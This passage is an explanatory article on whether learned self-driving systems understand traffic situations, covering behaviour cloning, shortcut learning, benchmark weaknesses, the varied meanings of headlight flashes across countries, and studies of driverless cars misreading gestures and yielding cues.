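# Can learned driving systems be trusted to understand traffic situations as human drivers do?

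## How people and neural networks learn to drive

An automated driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a car. Most such systems now contain neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers to examples. For driving, the examples are very often recordings of people at the wheel. Cars that use these networks already drive on public roads, but researchers and companies disagree about whether the networks have learned what a traffic situation means or only which movements of the wheel and pedals usually go with which images.

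### What a driver reads in a street

A driver may meet an oncoming van on a narrow residential street with cars parked along both sides. The van slows and stops just short of the narrowest stretch. Then a ball rolls out from between two parked cars.

The formal rules do little here beyond setting a speed limit and forbidding drivers to hit anything. Informal convention covers more, since many drivers assume that a vehicle stopping short of a gap is giving way. But the van may only be stopping to park, so the approaching driver still has to judge the van driver's intention. The ball matters because a child may be running after it, so a good driver slows down before any child appears. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate social common sense. Rules, conventions, intentions and the likely presence of unseen things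 make up situational context.

*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why drivers need more than legal norms. In congested traffic, the law forbids a collision during a lane change but does not specify how to get another driver to open a gap. Strict obedience can even mislead people, as when a car mechanically waits three seconds at a stop sign and others wonder why it does not move. Drivers settle such matters with explicit signals, which are acts meant to communicate, such as a headlight flash, horn or hand gesture, and with implicit signals, which are movements that reveal intention, such as the van's slowing. Wang and colleagues write that people often prefer implicit signals because a gesture is not always possible or efficient.

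Much of human driving doesn't involve interpreting the scene. Following the car in front, for example, is close to stimulus and response. People also drive familiar roads on habit, misjudge gaps and overlook cyclists in plain view. Learned systems should therefore be compared with an attentive driver, and a system's mistake does not by itself prove that it lacks an ability every human has. The recordings of human driving used to train neural networks also contain these habits and mistakes.

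### From camera frames to a trajectory

An end-to-end policy is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor input directly into a planned path or control commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, a network that mapped road images to steering commands long before modern deep learning, and to PilotNet, which steered a real car from a front camera in 2016.

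A present-day policy usually has more cameras and more stages. The early layers of the network turn each camera frame into features, which are lists of numbers that encode what is in the image. Later layers combine the features from all cameras, and often from the last few moments, into one representation of the surroundings. In many designs, this representation is a kind of map seen from above. The network also receives the car's speed and a route instruction, because the right action at a crossroads depends on where the car is going. The final layers output a trajectory, the sequence of future positions planned for the car. A controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats with new frames.

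Some policies produce control commands directly instead of a trajectory. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described this approach in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). He estimates that thirty seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, plus route and speed data, can come to about two billion tokens (the units in which a network takes in data). The network has to reduce these to roughly two tokens, for the next steering and acceleration.

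A modular system, by contrast, has a perception part that lists the objects around the car, a prediction part that forecasts where each will go, and a planner that chooses a path. Each part may itself be learned. After a failure, engineers can check whether the ball was on the list. The weakness is that information can be lost between parts. If the perception part labels the ball "small debris", even an excellent planner gets no hint of a child. Tesla once used a modular system but, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts, scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design.

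The line between the designs is blurry. UniAD, an influential network from 2023, keeps recognisable stages for detection, tracking and prediction but organises them all around the final plan, which is why Guan and colleagues count it as end-to-end. The label alone doesn't show whether a system understands what a rolling ball implies.

### What the training rewards

Behaviour cloning means training a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the objective, which they call imitation learning, in essentially this form:

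$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded examples. In example $i$, $o_i$ is the observation, such as the camera frames and the car's speed, and $y_i$ is what the human driver did next, usually the path the car followed. The policy is $\pi$, its adjustable numbers are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the plan it produces from the observation. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that plan is from $y_i$, for instance in metres. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss as small as possible.

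The formula doesn't include the driver's reason for acting. Suppose the recorded driver braked for the ball. The training example records the whole street and the braking, so relying on any feature of the street that regularly accompanies braking will lower the loss, even if that feature didn't influence the driver's decision. A feature that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it is called a shortcut.

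Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy case that makes the mechanism plain. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures every star sat at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to guessing, because it had learned positions and ignored shape. Testing on more pictures of the original kind could never have exposed this. They add that large datasets usually still contain many shortcut opportunities, so sheer volume is no cure. (When an imitation learner relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause, researchers speak of causal confusion.)

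Behaviour cloning also makes it hard for a policy to recover from small errors. If the car drifts slightly off the lane centre, it reaches a position that careful human drivers seldom occupied, so the recordings contain few examples of how to correct from there. The next plan is slightly worse, the drift grows, and the car may end up off the road.

Reinforcement learning addresses that problem by letting the policy act, usually in simulation, and scoring the results. Training raises the average reward $R(\tau)$ over the stretches of driving $\tau$ that the policy produces. The policy can practise recovering from its own errors, but somebody must decide what earns reward. A well-timed yield is much harder to define than a collision is to penalise, and Yang and colleagues report that fixed rules often miss this sort of quality.

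*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving policy trained by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive among each other. The policy received +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This reward does not require it to follow conventions such as driving forwards or on the correct side of the road. Among cars that replayed recorded human movements, the policy caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenarios. A second version, also trained to stay close to a policy cloned from just 30 minutes of human driving, caused one in 0.7 per cent. An imitation learner trained on 52 days of driving caused one in 1.6 per cent. The policies received the positions of road users directly, not camera images, and the replayed cars could not react, so the results are only weak evidence about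 real streets. They do suggest that a policy can learn some of what people know about sharing a road from a small amount of human driving, and that this knowledge does not follow from the aim of arriving safely.

Language pre-training adds knowledge from outside driving. Developers start with a network already trained on large amounts of text and images, then adapt it to produce trajectories, often as tokens, the way a language model produces words. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are built this way, and many also write out reasons. The ball example shows the appeal, because few driving logs contain a ball followed by a child, while ordinary writing often connects balls with children. However, the model may not use that connection when it steers.

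### Tests that carry out the plan and tests that do not

In an open-loop test, the policy produces a plan from recorded data, and a program scores the plan without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on the road, the policy's actions change its later inputs. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they don't measure whether a policy recovers from its own errors.

A driving system can score well on tests that compare its planned path with a human driver's recorded path, even if it makes little use of its cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and a route command. On nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, its average distance from the human path was 0.35 metres. Two leading camera-based systems,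 VAD and UniAD, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they also received the car's own motion. When the researchers gave VAD blank images, its perception collapsed but its planned path hardly got worse.

The blind planner scored well because the car was driving straight on in 73.9 per cent of the data, where keeping the current speed and direction is nearly always right. It did worse than UniAD on a different measure, with its paths crossing the road edge in 2.93 per cent of cases, compared with 1.59 per cent for UniAD.

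Newer open-loop scores are better predictors of closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For seven methods, distance from the human path had no statistically significant relation to closed-loop driving in simulation (−0.36). For eight methods, the correlation was 0.90 for the aggregate score of the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks plans for collisions, staying on the road and progress. That is a strong link from a very small sample, and some methods still ranked differently on the two tests. The most cautious planner came third in the open-loop ranking but fifth in the closed-loop one, which penalizes driving too slowly. Even closed-loop scores are averages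 over many situations, so a system can score well while completely missing one rare cue.

### The dispute over understanding

One view is that understanding emerges when a single network is trained on enough driving data. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, defends a version of this view in Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve trains its networks partly as world models, which predict how a scene will develop, and Kendall regards this prediction as reasoning. As evidence he cites "emergent behavior" in which the car, at a turn with a blocked view, creeps forward until its cameras can see, then goes. But human drivers also creep forward at blind turns, so a network that only copied recordings of them could do the same. Kendall does not expect more data alone to make the system safe. With unlimited data, he says,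 driving would be "really just a lookup data table with some prior experience", which is not feasible.

Elluswamy makes a similar claim for Tesla. He showed one car waiting for the last of several chickens to cross the road, and another reversing and driving around some geese. He said the model "understands that the geese are actually not crossing". The clips are more interesting together than separately because the response differs with what the birds are doing. But a company chose the clips, and the scenes differ in many other ways. Elluswamy himself warns against spurious correlations between those two billion input tokens and the two output tokens that control the car.

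Yu and colleagues argue instead that driving needs explicit reasoning. They divide driving into a sensorimotor level (seeing and steering), an egocentric level (reacting to nearby road users and planning around them) and a social-cognitive level, which involves common sense, law and other people's intentions. They place seven challenges across the upper two levels: combining signals from different kinds of sensors, catching perception errors and invented objects, reasoning fast enough, keeping decisions physically possible, handling rare situations, obeying traffic law, and playing what they call the social game. They say current systems have barely begun to address the last three.

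Advocates of reasoning systems mainly argue that a driving system must work from general principles, because nobody can record every unusual event in advance and pattern matching becomes unreliable in situations unlike its examples. For example, an officer at roadworks might signal a car to stop while the traffic light is green. A reasoning system could rank the officer above the traffic light and the traffic light above the map, and stop even if it had never encountered that combination.

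The argument is plausible, but the survey supports it with invented scenes, and the system that fails in its main illustration runs on hand-written rules. These examples provide little evidence about an end-to-end policy trained on a great deal of driving. The proposed remedy, a large language model, is also a learned network and could learn shortcuts of its own. Yu and colleagues concede that such models are slow for vehicle control and sometimes hallucinate.

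A related demand is that a car model other minds. Wang and colleagues argue in the 2022 review of social interaction that a car must infer others' intentions and driving styles from what they do, and must move in ways that they can read. A car that cannot tell a pushy driver from a patient one will be unsafe or far too cautious.

Another view is that understanding is nothing more than the right pattern of responses. By this standard, a car understands balls in streets if it slows for the ball, ignores a drifting plastic bag and responds sensibly in streets it has never seen. Geirhos and colleagues do not propose this as a theory of understanding, but they come close to it in practice, because they distinguish an intended solution from a shortcut by whether it still works on unfamiliar data. Someone who thinks understanding requires reasoning can reply that no list of tests is complete, so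 it matters what produces the responses in untested cases. This is a good objection, but anyone who makes it also accepts that the difference would show in behaviour in new situations.

### Four questions to put to every case

All sides can therefore accept the same questions about behaviour, whatever they take understanding to be.

1. Does the system respond to the cue? The cleanest check is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input, holds the rest fixed and measures how the plan changes. Take the ball out of the images: if the car still brakes in the same place, it was not braking for the ball.

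2. Does it ignore things that merely accompany the cue? Balls turn up in narrow streets with parked cars. A policy that brakes in every such street will also brake when there is a ball, and will look wise for a moment.

3. Does its response change when context changes the cue's meaning? An officer's raised hand means stop to the traffic it faces and may mean nothing to a car on another road. A fixed reaction to raised hands gets one of the two wrong.

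4. Does the skill carry over to situations unlike its training? The ball might be a runaway scooter. Guan and colleagues cite a benchmark, Fail2Drive, on which strong policies got sharply worse when testers changed familiar scenes in controlled ways.

Counting accident-free miles doesn't settle any of these questions. Most miles contain no real cue; Elluswamy remarks that driving sampled at random from Tesla's fleet is mostly "boring highway driving". A car that ignores a cue also usually doesn't crash, because most balls that roll into the road have no child behind them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cue turns up once in 10,000 miles and that a car that always ignores it crashes in one encounter out of a hundred. Over a million miles the car would meet the cue a hundred times, and its chance of having no crash from this cause would still be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

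With far more miles, the blindness would eventually show up as crashes. But those miles still wouldn't show whether the car responds to the ball or to the parked cars, since the two keep appearing together, and miles driven in the cities where the company collected its recordings are little guide to how the car would drive elsewhere. A mileage record can help estimate how often a car crashes on the roads where it drives, which is worth knowing. Finding out what the car responds to requires examining particular encounters and asking what would have happened if one thing had been different.

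## What a flash of headlights means

A driver flashes the headlights by switching them briefly to full beam. The flash is an explicit signal, but it has no fixed meaning. On the narrow street described earlier, a flash from the van that has stopped short of the gap probably means its driver is giving way. If the van were still approaching at full speed, the same flash would more likely be a warning to keep out.

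The sociolinguist Soudi (2018) lists four other uses in *Driverless cars might follow the rules of the road*. A flash can mean that police are checking speeds ahead, that the other driver's full beams are too bright, or that the other driver has forgotten to switch the headlights on. It can also mean "go ahead" when nobody is sure who has right of way. Soudi writes that people work out which meaning applies from the time of day, the type of road and the weather.

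Some of these messages matter little to a self-driving car. One with automatic headlights rarely needs a reminder to turn them on, and one that keeps to the speed limit doesn't need a warning about a speed trap. But at a junction or a narrow gap, the most likely meanings are "go ahead" and "I am coming through", which call for opposite actions. A policy that confuses them may drive into the gap just as the other car does.

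### Official rules and everyday custom

Even in Britain's official rules, the meaning of a headlight flash depends on who is flashing and from where. Rule 110 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* reads, "Only flash your headlights to let other road users know that you are there." Rule 111 covers drivers who see a flash: "Never assume that flashing headlights is a signal inviting you to proceed." They should use their own judgement and proceed carefully. Under Rule 106, however, the police may flash their headlights, usually from behind, to stop a driver, who must then pull over.

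British drivers often use a flash more loosely, as an offer to let somebody go first. During the 2010–2015 parliament, a petition on UK Parliament's website, *flashing headlights should mean 'you have my permission to go'*, asked for official recognition of this custom. The petitioner claimed that almost everyone flashes to give way or to say thank you, and thought that crashes probably happen because other drivers flash to mean "don't go". The petitioner admitted having no statistics, so the petition suggests that the confusion exists but doesn't show how common it is.

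Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* (2021) includes an examiner's account of the confusion a flash can cause. A learner called Emily was taking her driving test on a residential road and was about to steer around some parked cars. An oncoming driver, who had slowed and was signalling to turn right into a side road on Emily's left, flashed their headlights. Emily told the examiner, "He's flashing me through", and carried on. A third driver, waiting in the side road with a view blocked by the parked cars, apparently also took the flash as an invitation and pulled out in front of her. She braked hard and avoided a crash.

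The examiner never learned who the flash was for. Emily's reading was reasonable, since the car had flashed and slowed. But it was slowing to turn, and would have slowed whether or not its driver meant to let anyone through. To see the danger, she would have needed to notice the indicator and the driver in the side road, and to realise that this driver could see the flash too.

In Germany, drivers may flash their headlights only when overtaking outside built-up areas or when they think they or others are in danger, Rüghmeiner (2023) explains in *Honking Your Horn, Flashing Your Headlights*, an article for the vehicle-inspection company DEKRA. Flashing to greet somebody or to warn of a speed camera is, strictly speaking, an offence, and simple misuse can cost five to ten euros. A German driver who sees a flash from behind on a fast road therefore has good reason to think somebody wants to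 overtake, a use the British rule does not mention.

A German court has also considered almost exactly the situation of the narrow gap. In 2022, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled on a dispute between a driver turning left and one going straight on, according to headnotes printed by the legal publisher Haufe. The court held that even if the driver with priority had slowed sharply and flashed their headlights, this would not be enough to show that they had given up priority. It noted that a headlight flash has other purposes in law. German drivers may rely on another driver giving up priority only after reaching an understanding with them, and these two signals together do not amount to one.

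Austrian law lets drivers flash their headlights instead of sounding the horn. JUSLINE's *§ 22 StVO 1960*, an online text of the traffic code, allows this where safety requires a warning, as long as the light is sufficient and does not dazzle.

Japanese drivers call the flash "passing". According to *ドライバー間の慣習的合図「パッシング」の危険性に関するモデル分析* (a model analysis of the danger of this signal; Fukuyama and Kita, 2000), some drivers take it to mean "I yield" and others "I won't yield". The paper models drivers from areas with different local conventions meeting repeatedly on a shared road network, to study which meaning survives in the long run, or how the two coexist if both do. If conventions can differ between neighbouring areas, a developer can't solve the problem by giving the car one setting per country.

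A network trained on human driving would learn the local custom, even where it differs from the official rule. In Britain, it could learn to treat a flash as an invitation to proceed, which Rule 111 of the Highway Code warns against. But ignoring every flash would also be a mistake, because even an unreliable signal carries some information. The rule's advice to use judgement amounts to treating the flash as one piece of evidence among others, which is roughly what good drivers do.

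### How often drivers flash

A network can learn this from recordings only if they contain flashes. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) counted how often drivers signal to pedestrians crossing the road. In November and December 2017, their observers stood at six sites: one junction each in Leeds, Athens and Munich, plus a traffic island, a zebra crossing and an unmarked crossing place in Munich. One observer watched a pedestrian while another watched the approaching driver, and both described what they saw into a voice recorder. In 701 cases a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same stretch of road at about the same time.

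Records of vehicle signals exist for 697 of these encounters. They contain two headlight flashes, one in Leeds and one in Athens, and no use of the horn. In 475 encounters, observers could tell whether the driver made a hand gesture, and they saw 19 gestures. Slowing was far more common, and 180 of the 701 vehicles did so for the pedestrian under observation.

| What the driver did | Cases | Encounters with a record |
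|---|---|---|
| Flashed the headlights | 2 | 697 |
| Sounded the horn | 0 | 697 |
| Gestured by hand | 19 | 475 |
| Slowed for the observed pedestrian | 180 | 701 |

The pattern held in all three cities, so it is unlikely to be a local quirk. But nearly all of these roads had a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the observers avoided rush hour. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit signals on slower streets and in deadlocks, where someone has to settle who goes first.

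Lee's team did not study flashes between drivers, and they call for research on encounters between vehicles. Drivers may well flash each other more often than they flash pedestrians, because two drivers approaching a narrow gap are usually too far apart to see each other's hands. Fukuyama and Kita cite a Japanese survey that found about twenty kinds of informal signal between vehicles, some with several meanings. But a list of signals doesn't show how often drivers use them. To measure that, observers would need to count encounters at narrow gaps and junctions, using the approach Lee's team took.

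### Weighing the flash against the car's movement

An example with invented numbers shows how a driver could use an oncoming car's movement to help interpret its flash. Suppose the car flashes at a narrow gap. Before looking at anything else, she gives "go ahead" a probability of 0.5, "I am coming through" 0.4 and "hazard ahead" 0.1. She also knows that drivers slow down about 90 per cent of the time when they mean "go ahead", 10 per cent when they are coming through and 30 per cent when they are warning of a hazard.

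The car slows. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of "go ahead" is the share of all slowing cars whose drivers meant it:

$$P(\text{go ahead}\mid\text{slows})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.4\times0.1+0.1\times0.3}=\frac{0.45}{0.52}\approx0.87$$

If the car keeps its speed, the same calculation uses the chances of not slowing, which are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7:

$$P(\text{go ahead}\mid\text{keeps speed})=\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.4\times0.9+0.1\times0.7}=\frac{0.05}{0.48}\approx0.10$$

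In that case, the probability that the flash means "I am coming through" rises to 0.75. The flash alone gave the driver about equal reason to go or wait, but the car's movement adds strong reason to wait.

A 0.87 probability that the flash means "go ahead" is still too low to act on without checking. Entering the gap would be right in 45% of all flash encounters and wrong in 7%, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong entry is less than about 6.4 times as bad as a needless wait. A head-on collision is far worse than that. The Hamm court's refusal to treat slowing and a flash as a waiver looks sensible on these figures. A careful driver would keep watching to see whether the other car stops. Suppose that, among cars that have slowed, the chance of going on to stop short of the gap is 0.8 if the flash means "go ahead", 0.02 if it means "I am coming through" and 0.1 if it means "hazard". Once the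 car has stopped, the probability of "go ahead" rises to about 0.99.

Suppose a policy never responds to the flash, but enters the gap whenever the oncoming car slows and waits whenever it doesn't. This shortcut gives the right choice in 88 per cent of these flash encounters, correctly entering in 45 per cent and correctly waiting in 43 per cent. A driver who knew every probability above and chose whichever action was more likely to be right would make the same choices, and so be right equally often. Because every recording contains a flash, the recordings don't show what either would do without one.

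Recordings without a flash don't expose this policy either, since there is no flash for it to miss. Only a comparison of recordings with and without a flash shows a difference. A car that slows without flashing may be about to park or turn, so a human driver may wait until it has almost stopped. After a flash, she may set off a second sooner, and a cloned policy that ignores flashes would then be about a second late. If flashes between drivers were as rare as Lee's team found flashes towards pedestrians to be, about one encounter in 350, the delay would average three thousandths of a second per encounter, leaving behaviour cloning very little error to remove.

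The shortcut becomes dangerous where the custom is different. Suppose that in another region only 10 per cent of flashes mean "go ahead", 80 per cent mean "I am coming through" and 10 per cent still warn of a hazard. If drivers in each of these groups slow as often as before, the probability of "go ahead" after a flash and slowing is only 0.45. A driver who knows the region should wait for a clearer sign, but the policy that responds only to slowing would enter.

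### What a network needs in order to see a flash

A policy might also fail to respond to flashes because its input barely contains them. Suppose a flash lasts three tenths of a second. A camera system that passes ten frames a second to the network captures it in about three frames. At two frames a second, frames are half a second apart, so four flashes out of ten fall entirely between frames, and no amount of training would help the network detect them.

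The lamp is also small in the image. A headlight 15 centimetres wide at a distance of 50 metres covers about 0.17 degrees of the view, which is about three pixels on a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across 100 degrees. If developers shrink the image to a quarter of its width to save computing time, the lamp is less than one pixel wide.

Exposure, the time during which the sensor collects light for each frame, also makes flashes hard to identify. At night, dipped headlights may already push the pixels to their maximum value, so full beam adds only a wider glare. In strong sunlight, the lamp may hardly stand out from the bright paint around it. Some LED lamps switch on and off too fast for people to notice, but a very short exposure can fall in an off phase, so a steady lamp seems to flicker in the recording. A car going over a speed bump also seems to flash its headlights, to the eye as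 well as the camera, because its beams tilt up for a moment. A network that treats every sudden brightening as a signal would misclassify both effects as deliberate flashes.

The network then has to compare frames, because a single bright frame could come from a car that has been on full beam for miles. To recognise a flash, it also needs the darker frames before and after. Slowing takes even longer to see. If a car travelling at 10 metres a second brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, after one second it is only a metre behind where it would otherwise have been. From 40 metres away, this changes its size in the image by a few per cent. By the time the slowing is clear, the flash is over, so the network must have kept some record of it for a second or more. Ashok Elluswamy's estimate of Tesla's input includes thirty seconds of video, which would be plenty, but because a few bright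 pixels so rarely matter, training does little to make a network preserve them.

Even a network that detects a flash of headlights may not use it. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) discuss methods that infer people's intentions from brake lights, posture and gaze in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a survey of about 400 publications. They treat getting the planner to use such evidence as a separate requirement, and the same holds for headlights. In a modular system, the planner would never receive the flash if the perception module's output had no field for a car's lights. In an end-to-end policy, researchers might be able to recover the flash from the network's internal features even though it never changes the trajectory.

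### Four scenes at a narrow gap

Varying the flash and the slowing separately solves this problem. The self-driving car approaches a narrow gap, and an oncoming car either flashes its headlights or doesn't, and either slows or keeps its speed. The four resulting scenes are otherwise identical. The table shows what four imaginary policies would do in each.

| Oncoming car | Responds only to slowing | Treats every flash as "go" | Weighs both, where a flash usually offers way | Weighs both, where a flash usually claims way |
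|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashes and slows | Enters | Enters | Enters early | Waits for a clearer sign |
| Slows without flashing | Enters | Waits | Enters late | Enters late |
| Flashes and keeps speed | Waits | Enters | Waits | Waits |
| Keeps speed without flashing | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits |

Entering or waiting is a crude measure, because a policy may respond to the flash by hesitating a little less. A finer one is $D$, the distance that the policy plans to advance in the next three seconds. The effect of the flash is then a simple difference, which the tester calculates once for a slowing car and once for a car that keeps its speed:

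$$E_{\text{slows}}=D_{\text{flash, slows}}-D_{\text{no flash, slows}}$$

$$E_{\text{keeps}}=D_{\text{flash, keeps}}-D_{\text{no flash, keeps}}$$

Both differences are zero for a policy that responds only to slowing, however well it drives otherwise, and positive for one that treats every flash as an invitation. A policy that has learned the usual British custom should have a positive $E_{\text{slows}}$ and a zero or negative $E_{\text{keeps}}$, since a flash from a car that isn't slowing is a reason to hold back. The distances must be chosen so that a flash could change what the policy does. If the gap is so tight that the policy would stop for any oncoming car, both differences are zero whatever it has learned about flashes.

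Testers would then repeat the four scenes in places where drivers usually flash to claim the right of way. $E_{\text{slows}}$ should turn negative there, because a flash makes a slowing car less likely to be yielding. A fixed reaction to flashes cannot change sign. But the policy's input must indicate its location, for example through road signs, number plates or a location signal. If the developers instead retrain the policy on local recordings, a reversal shows that it can learn the local meaning of a flash from training, but not that it can adjust when it crosses a border.

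A few more scenes would rule out simpler explanations. Testers could replace the flash with a glint of sunlight on the windscreen, or with a speed bump that tilts the beams, to find out whether any brightening has the same effect. They could also move the flash to a parked car, or rebuild Emily's near-crash by adding an indicator to the slowing car and a driver waiting in the side road. A policy that has learned "flash plus slowing means go" would pass the four basic scenes but still go in this one. A competent policy should hold back, because the turn explains the slowing and the waiting driver may be about to act on the flash.

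Existing recordings are enough for part of this test. An editor can brighten the headlights in a few frames and change nothing else, which gives a clean counterfactual test of the flash in an open-loop setting. Changing how the car slows is harder because its size and position must change in every later frame, so that half of the test needs a simulator or a closed track. A closed-loop run also shows what the policy does next, such as whether it abandons its maneuver when a car that flashed and slowed speeds up again. A simulator must render the headlights realistically in the camera images, or a policy that handles real flashes might miss the artificial ones.

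The test also needs human drivers, because the probabilities in the worked example and the responses listed as good in the table are invented. Testing attentive local drivers in the same four scenes would show how much a flash changes what people do. If it changes very little, ignoring flashes would be a smaller flaw in a policy than it seems.

### What driving systems do with a flash

Soudi asked in 2018 how an autonomous vehicle would react to flashing headlights, but he reported no test that would answer the question. His own encounter with an autonomous car in Pittsburgh involved a different custom, the "Pittsburgh left". He turned left across the car's path just as the traffic light went green, and it let him go, which he found polite. But the car may have been slow to pull away, or it may have waited for him as it would for any obstacle. The person on board may also have intervened.

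Videos from car owners would have the same problem. A clip of a car moving off after a flash typically shows only the scene where the other car flashes and slows, so viewers cannot tell what the first car would have done without the flash. More clips would not help if the other car slows in all of them. A company's statement that its cars recognise flashing headlights would be a claim about detection, and would need results from the other three scenes to count as evidence about driving.

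Lee's team observed human drivers, and Fukuyama and Kita modelled them, but neither study tested how a driving system responds to a flash. The studies therefore don't show whether cars from Tesla, Wayve or Waymo respond to a flash at all, or only to the slowing that often comes with it. Developers may have tested this without publishing the results.

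## Giving way and hand gestures

Drivers at a narrow gap mostly settle who goes first by how they move their cars. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* examines 100 filmed encounters at a two-sided bottleneck in Braunschweig, Germany, recording the type, order and length of each driver's signals. Explicit signals, such as headlight flashes, indicators and hand gestures, played only a minor role.

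The first change was usually that one driver braked, and in most cases that driver went second. Drivers who went second also stopped or pulled towards the side of the road more often. Those who went first accelerated more often and for longer, and moved towards the middle. The researchers found no informal rule linking the order of arrival to the order of passing, so a self-driving car could not rely on "first come, first served".

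A driver who has decided to wait will brake anyway, so the videos don't prove that the other driver set off because of the braking. But a car that only needs to predict who will go first can use the braking either way. A policy that responds to slowing and ignores flashes is therefore using a good cue in most of these encounters, even though it would fail some of the flash tests described earlier.

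For *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) coded videos of pedestrians and drivers in busy traffic, where they had to negotiate quickly. They found that eye contact did not play a major role when pedestrians crossed, and that pedestrians were guided more by how vehicles moved. Explicit signals were as rare as Lee's team had found. The absence of a human driver may therefore be less of a handicap than it seems, provided that the car moves in a way people can understand.

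### Cars that stopped and then changed their minds

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen presented *The Halting Problem*, a study of how self-driving cars handle these negotiations, at a human–computer interaction conference in April 2023. They used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). They examined individual sequences closely instead of counting events across the whole set. The cars were from Tesla and from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

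Choi's *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes two of the episodes. In one, a family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family started to cross, the car moved off at the same moment, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolled down the window and apologised for the car.

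The car made two mistakes here. It didn't act on the wave, which wasted some time, and then it drove off after a long stop that the family had reasonably taken as an offer to let them cross. The second mistake was the dangerous one, and the car could have avoided it without understanding gestures, by staying where it was when people stepped into the road.

In the other episode, a self-driving car had the right of way at an intersection but let five other cars go first. Brown attributed this to timing. The car did not treat the other drivers' slowing as a sign that they meant to yield. Its waiting probably made things worse, because a driver who slows to let someone through and sees no response after a second or two will usually go first instead.

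Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, first published by The Conversation, writes that road users combine elements of driving to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. He also writes that self-driving cars tend to stop in the middle of the road whenever they perceive a problem. A pedestrian at the kerb sees this as an offer to give way, though the car may be stopping only out of caution.

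These episodes show that the failures happened, but not how often. Enthusiasts filmed the rides and chose what to upload, and they had good reason to upload the strange moments. The study also has no comparison with human drivers, who can also wave each other on and then set off at the same time. The footage is from early 2023 or before, and both companies have had years to change their software since then.

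Brown has not changed his view. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says that people drive slowly or quickly to show their intentions and that computers struggle to understand this. That is an expert's judgement, and establishing whether it is true of the cars now on the road would take new footage.

A simulator experiment gives some idea of what better timing would achieve. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked 50 licensed drivers from New York City to drive in virtual reality. Each driver met a self-driving car 12 times at intersections without traffic lights, always arriving at about the same time as the car. One version of the car decided whether to yield using a neural network trained on earlier encounters between human drivers. If the network's output was not to cross, the car kept slowing down and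 ran the network again. A second version always yielded, and a third never did.

Drivers hesitated less and felt less stress with the version that responded to them. The three versions differed only in how they moved, so a car can apparently make these encounters much smoother without gestures or lights. However, the responsive version was also the only one that drove in a familiar, human style, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. It also measured how people felt about an experimental program, not whether a commercial system can recognize their intentions.

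### Naming a gesture and choosing a response

Hand gestures are a harder test because the same movement can mean different things, or nothing. Researchers have mostly tested vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. These models don't drive, but they are the basis of VLA models.

Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, filmed one actor making traffic gestures against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. They cut the eight clips, each one to four seconds long, into eight-frame snippets and asked three small models to choose among nine labels, such as "Stop", "Reverse" and "Follow". They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 for perfect answers and falls when a model misses a gesture or reports one wrongly. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, compared with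 0.70 for labels based on descriptions by licensed drivers.

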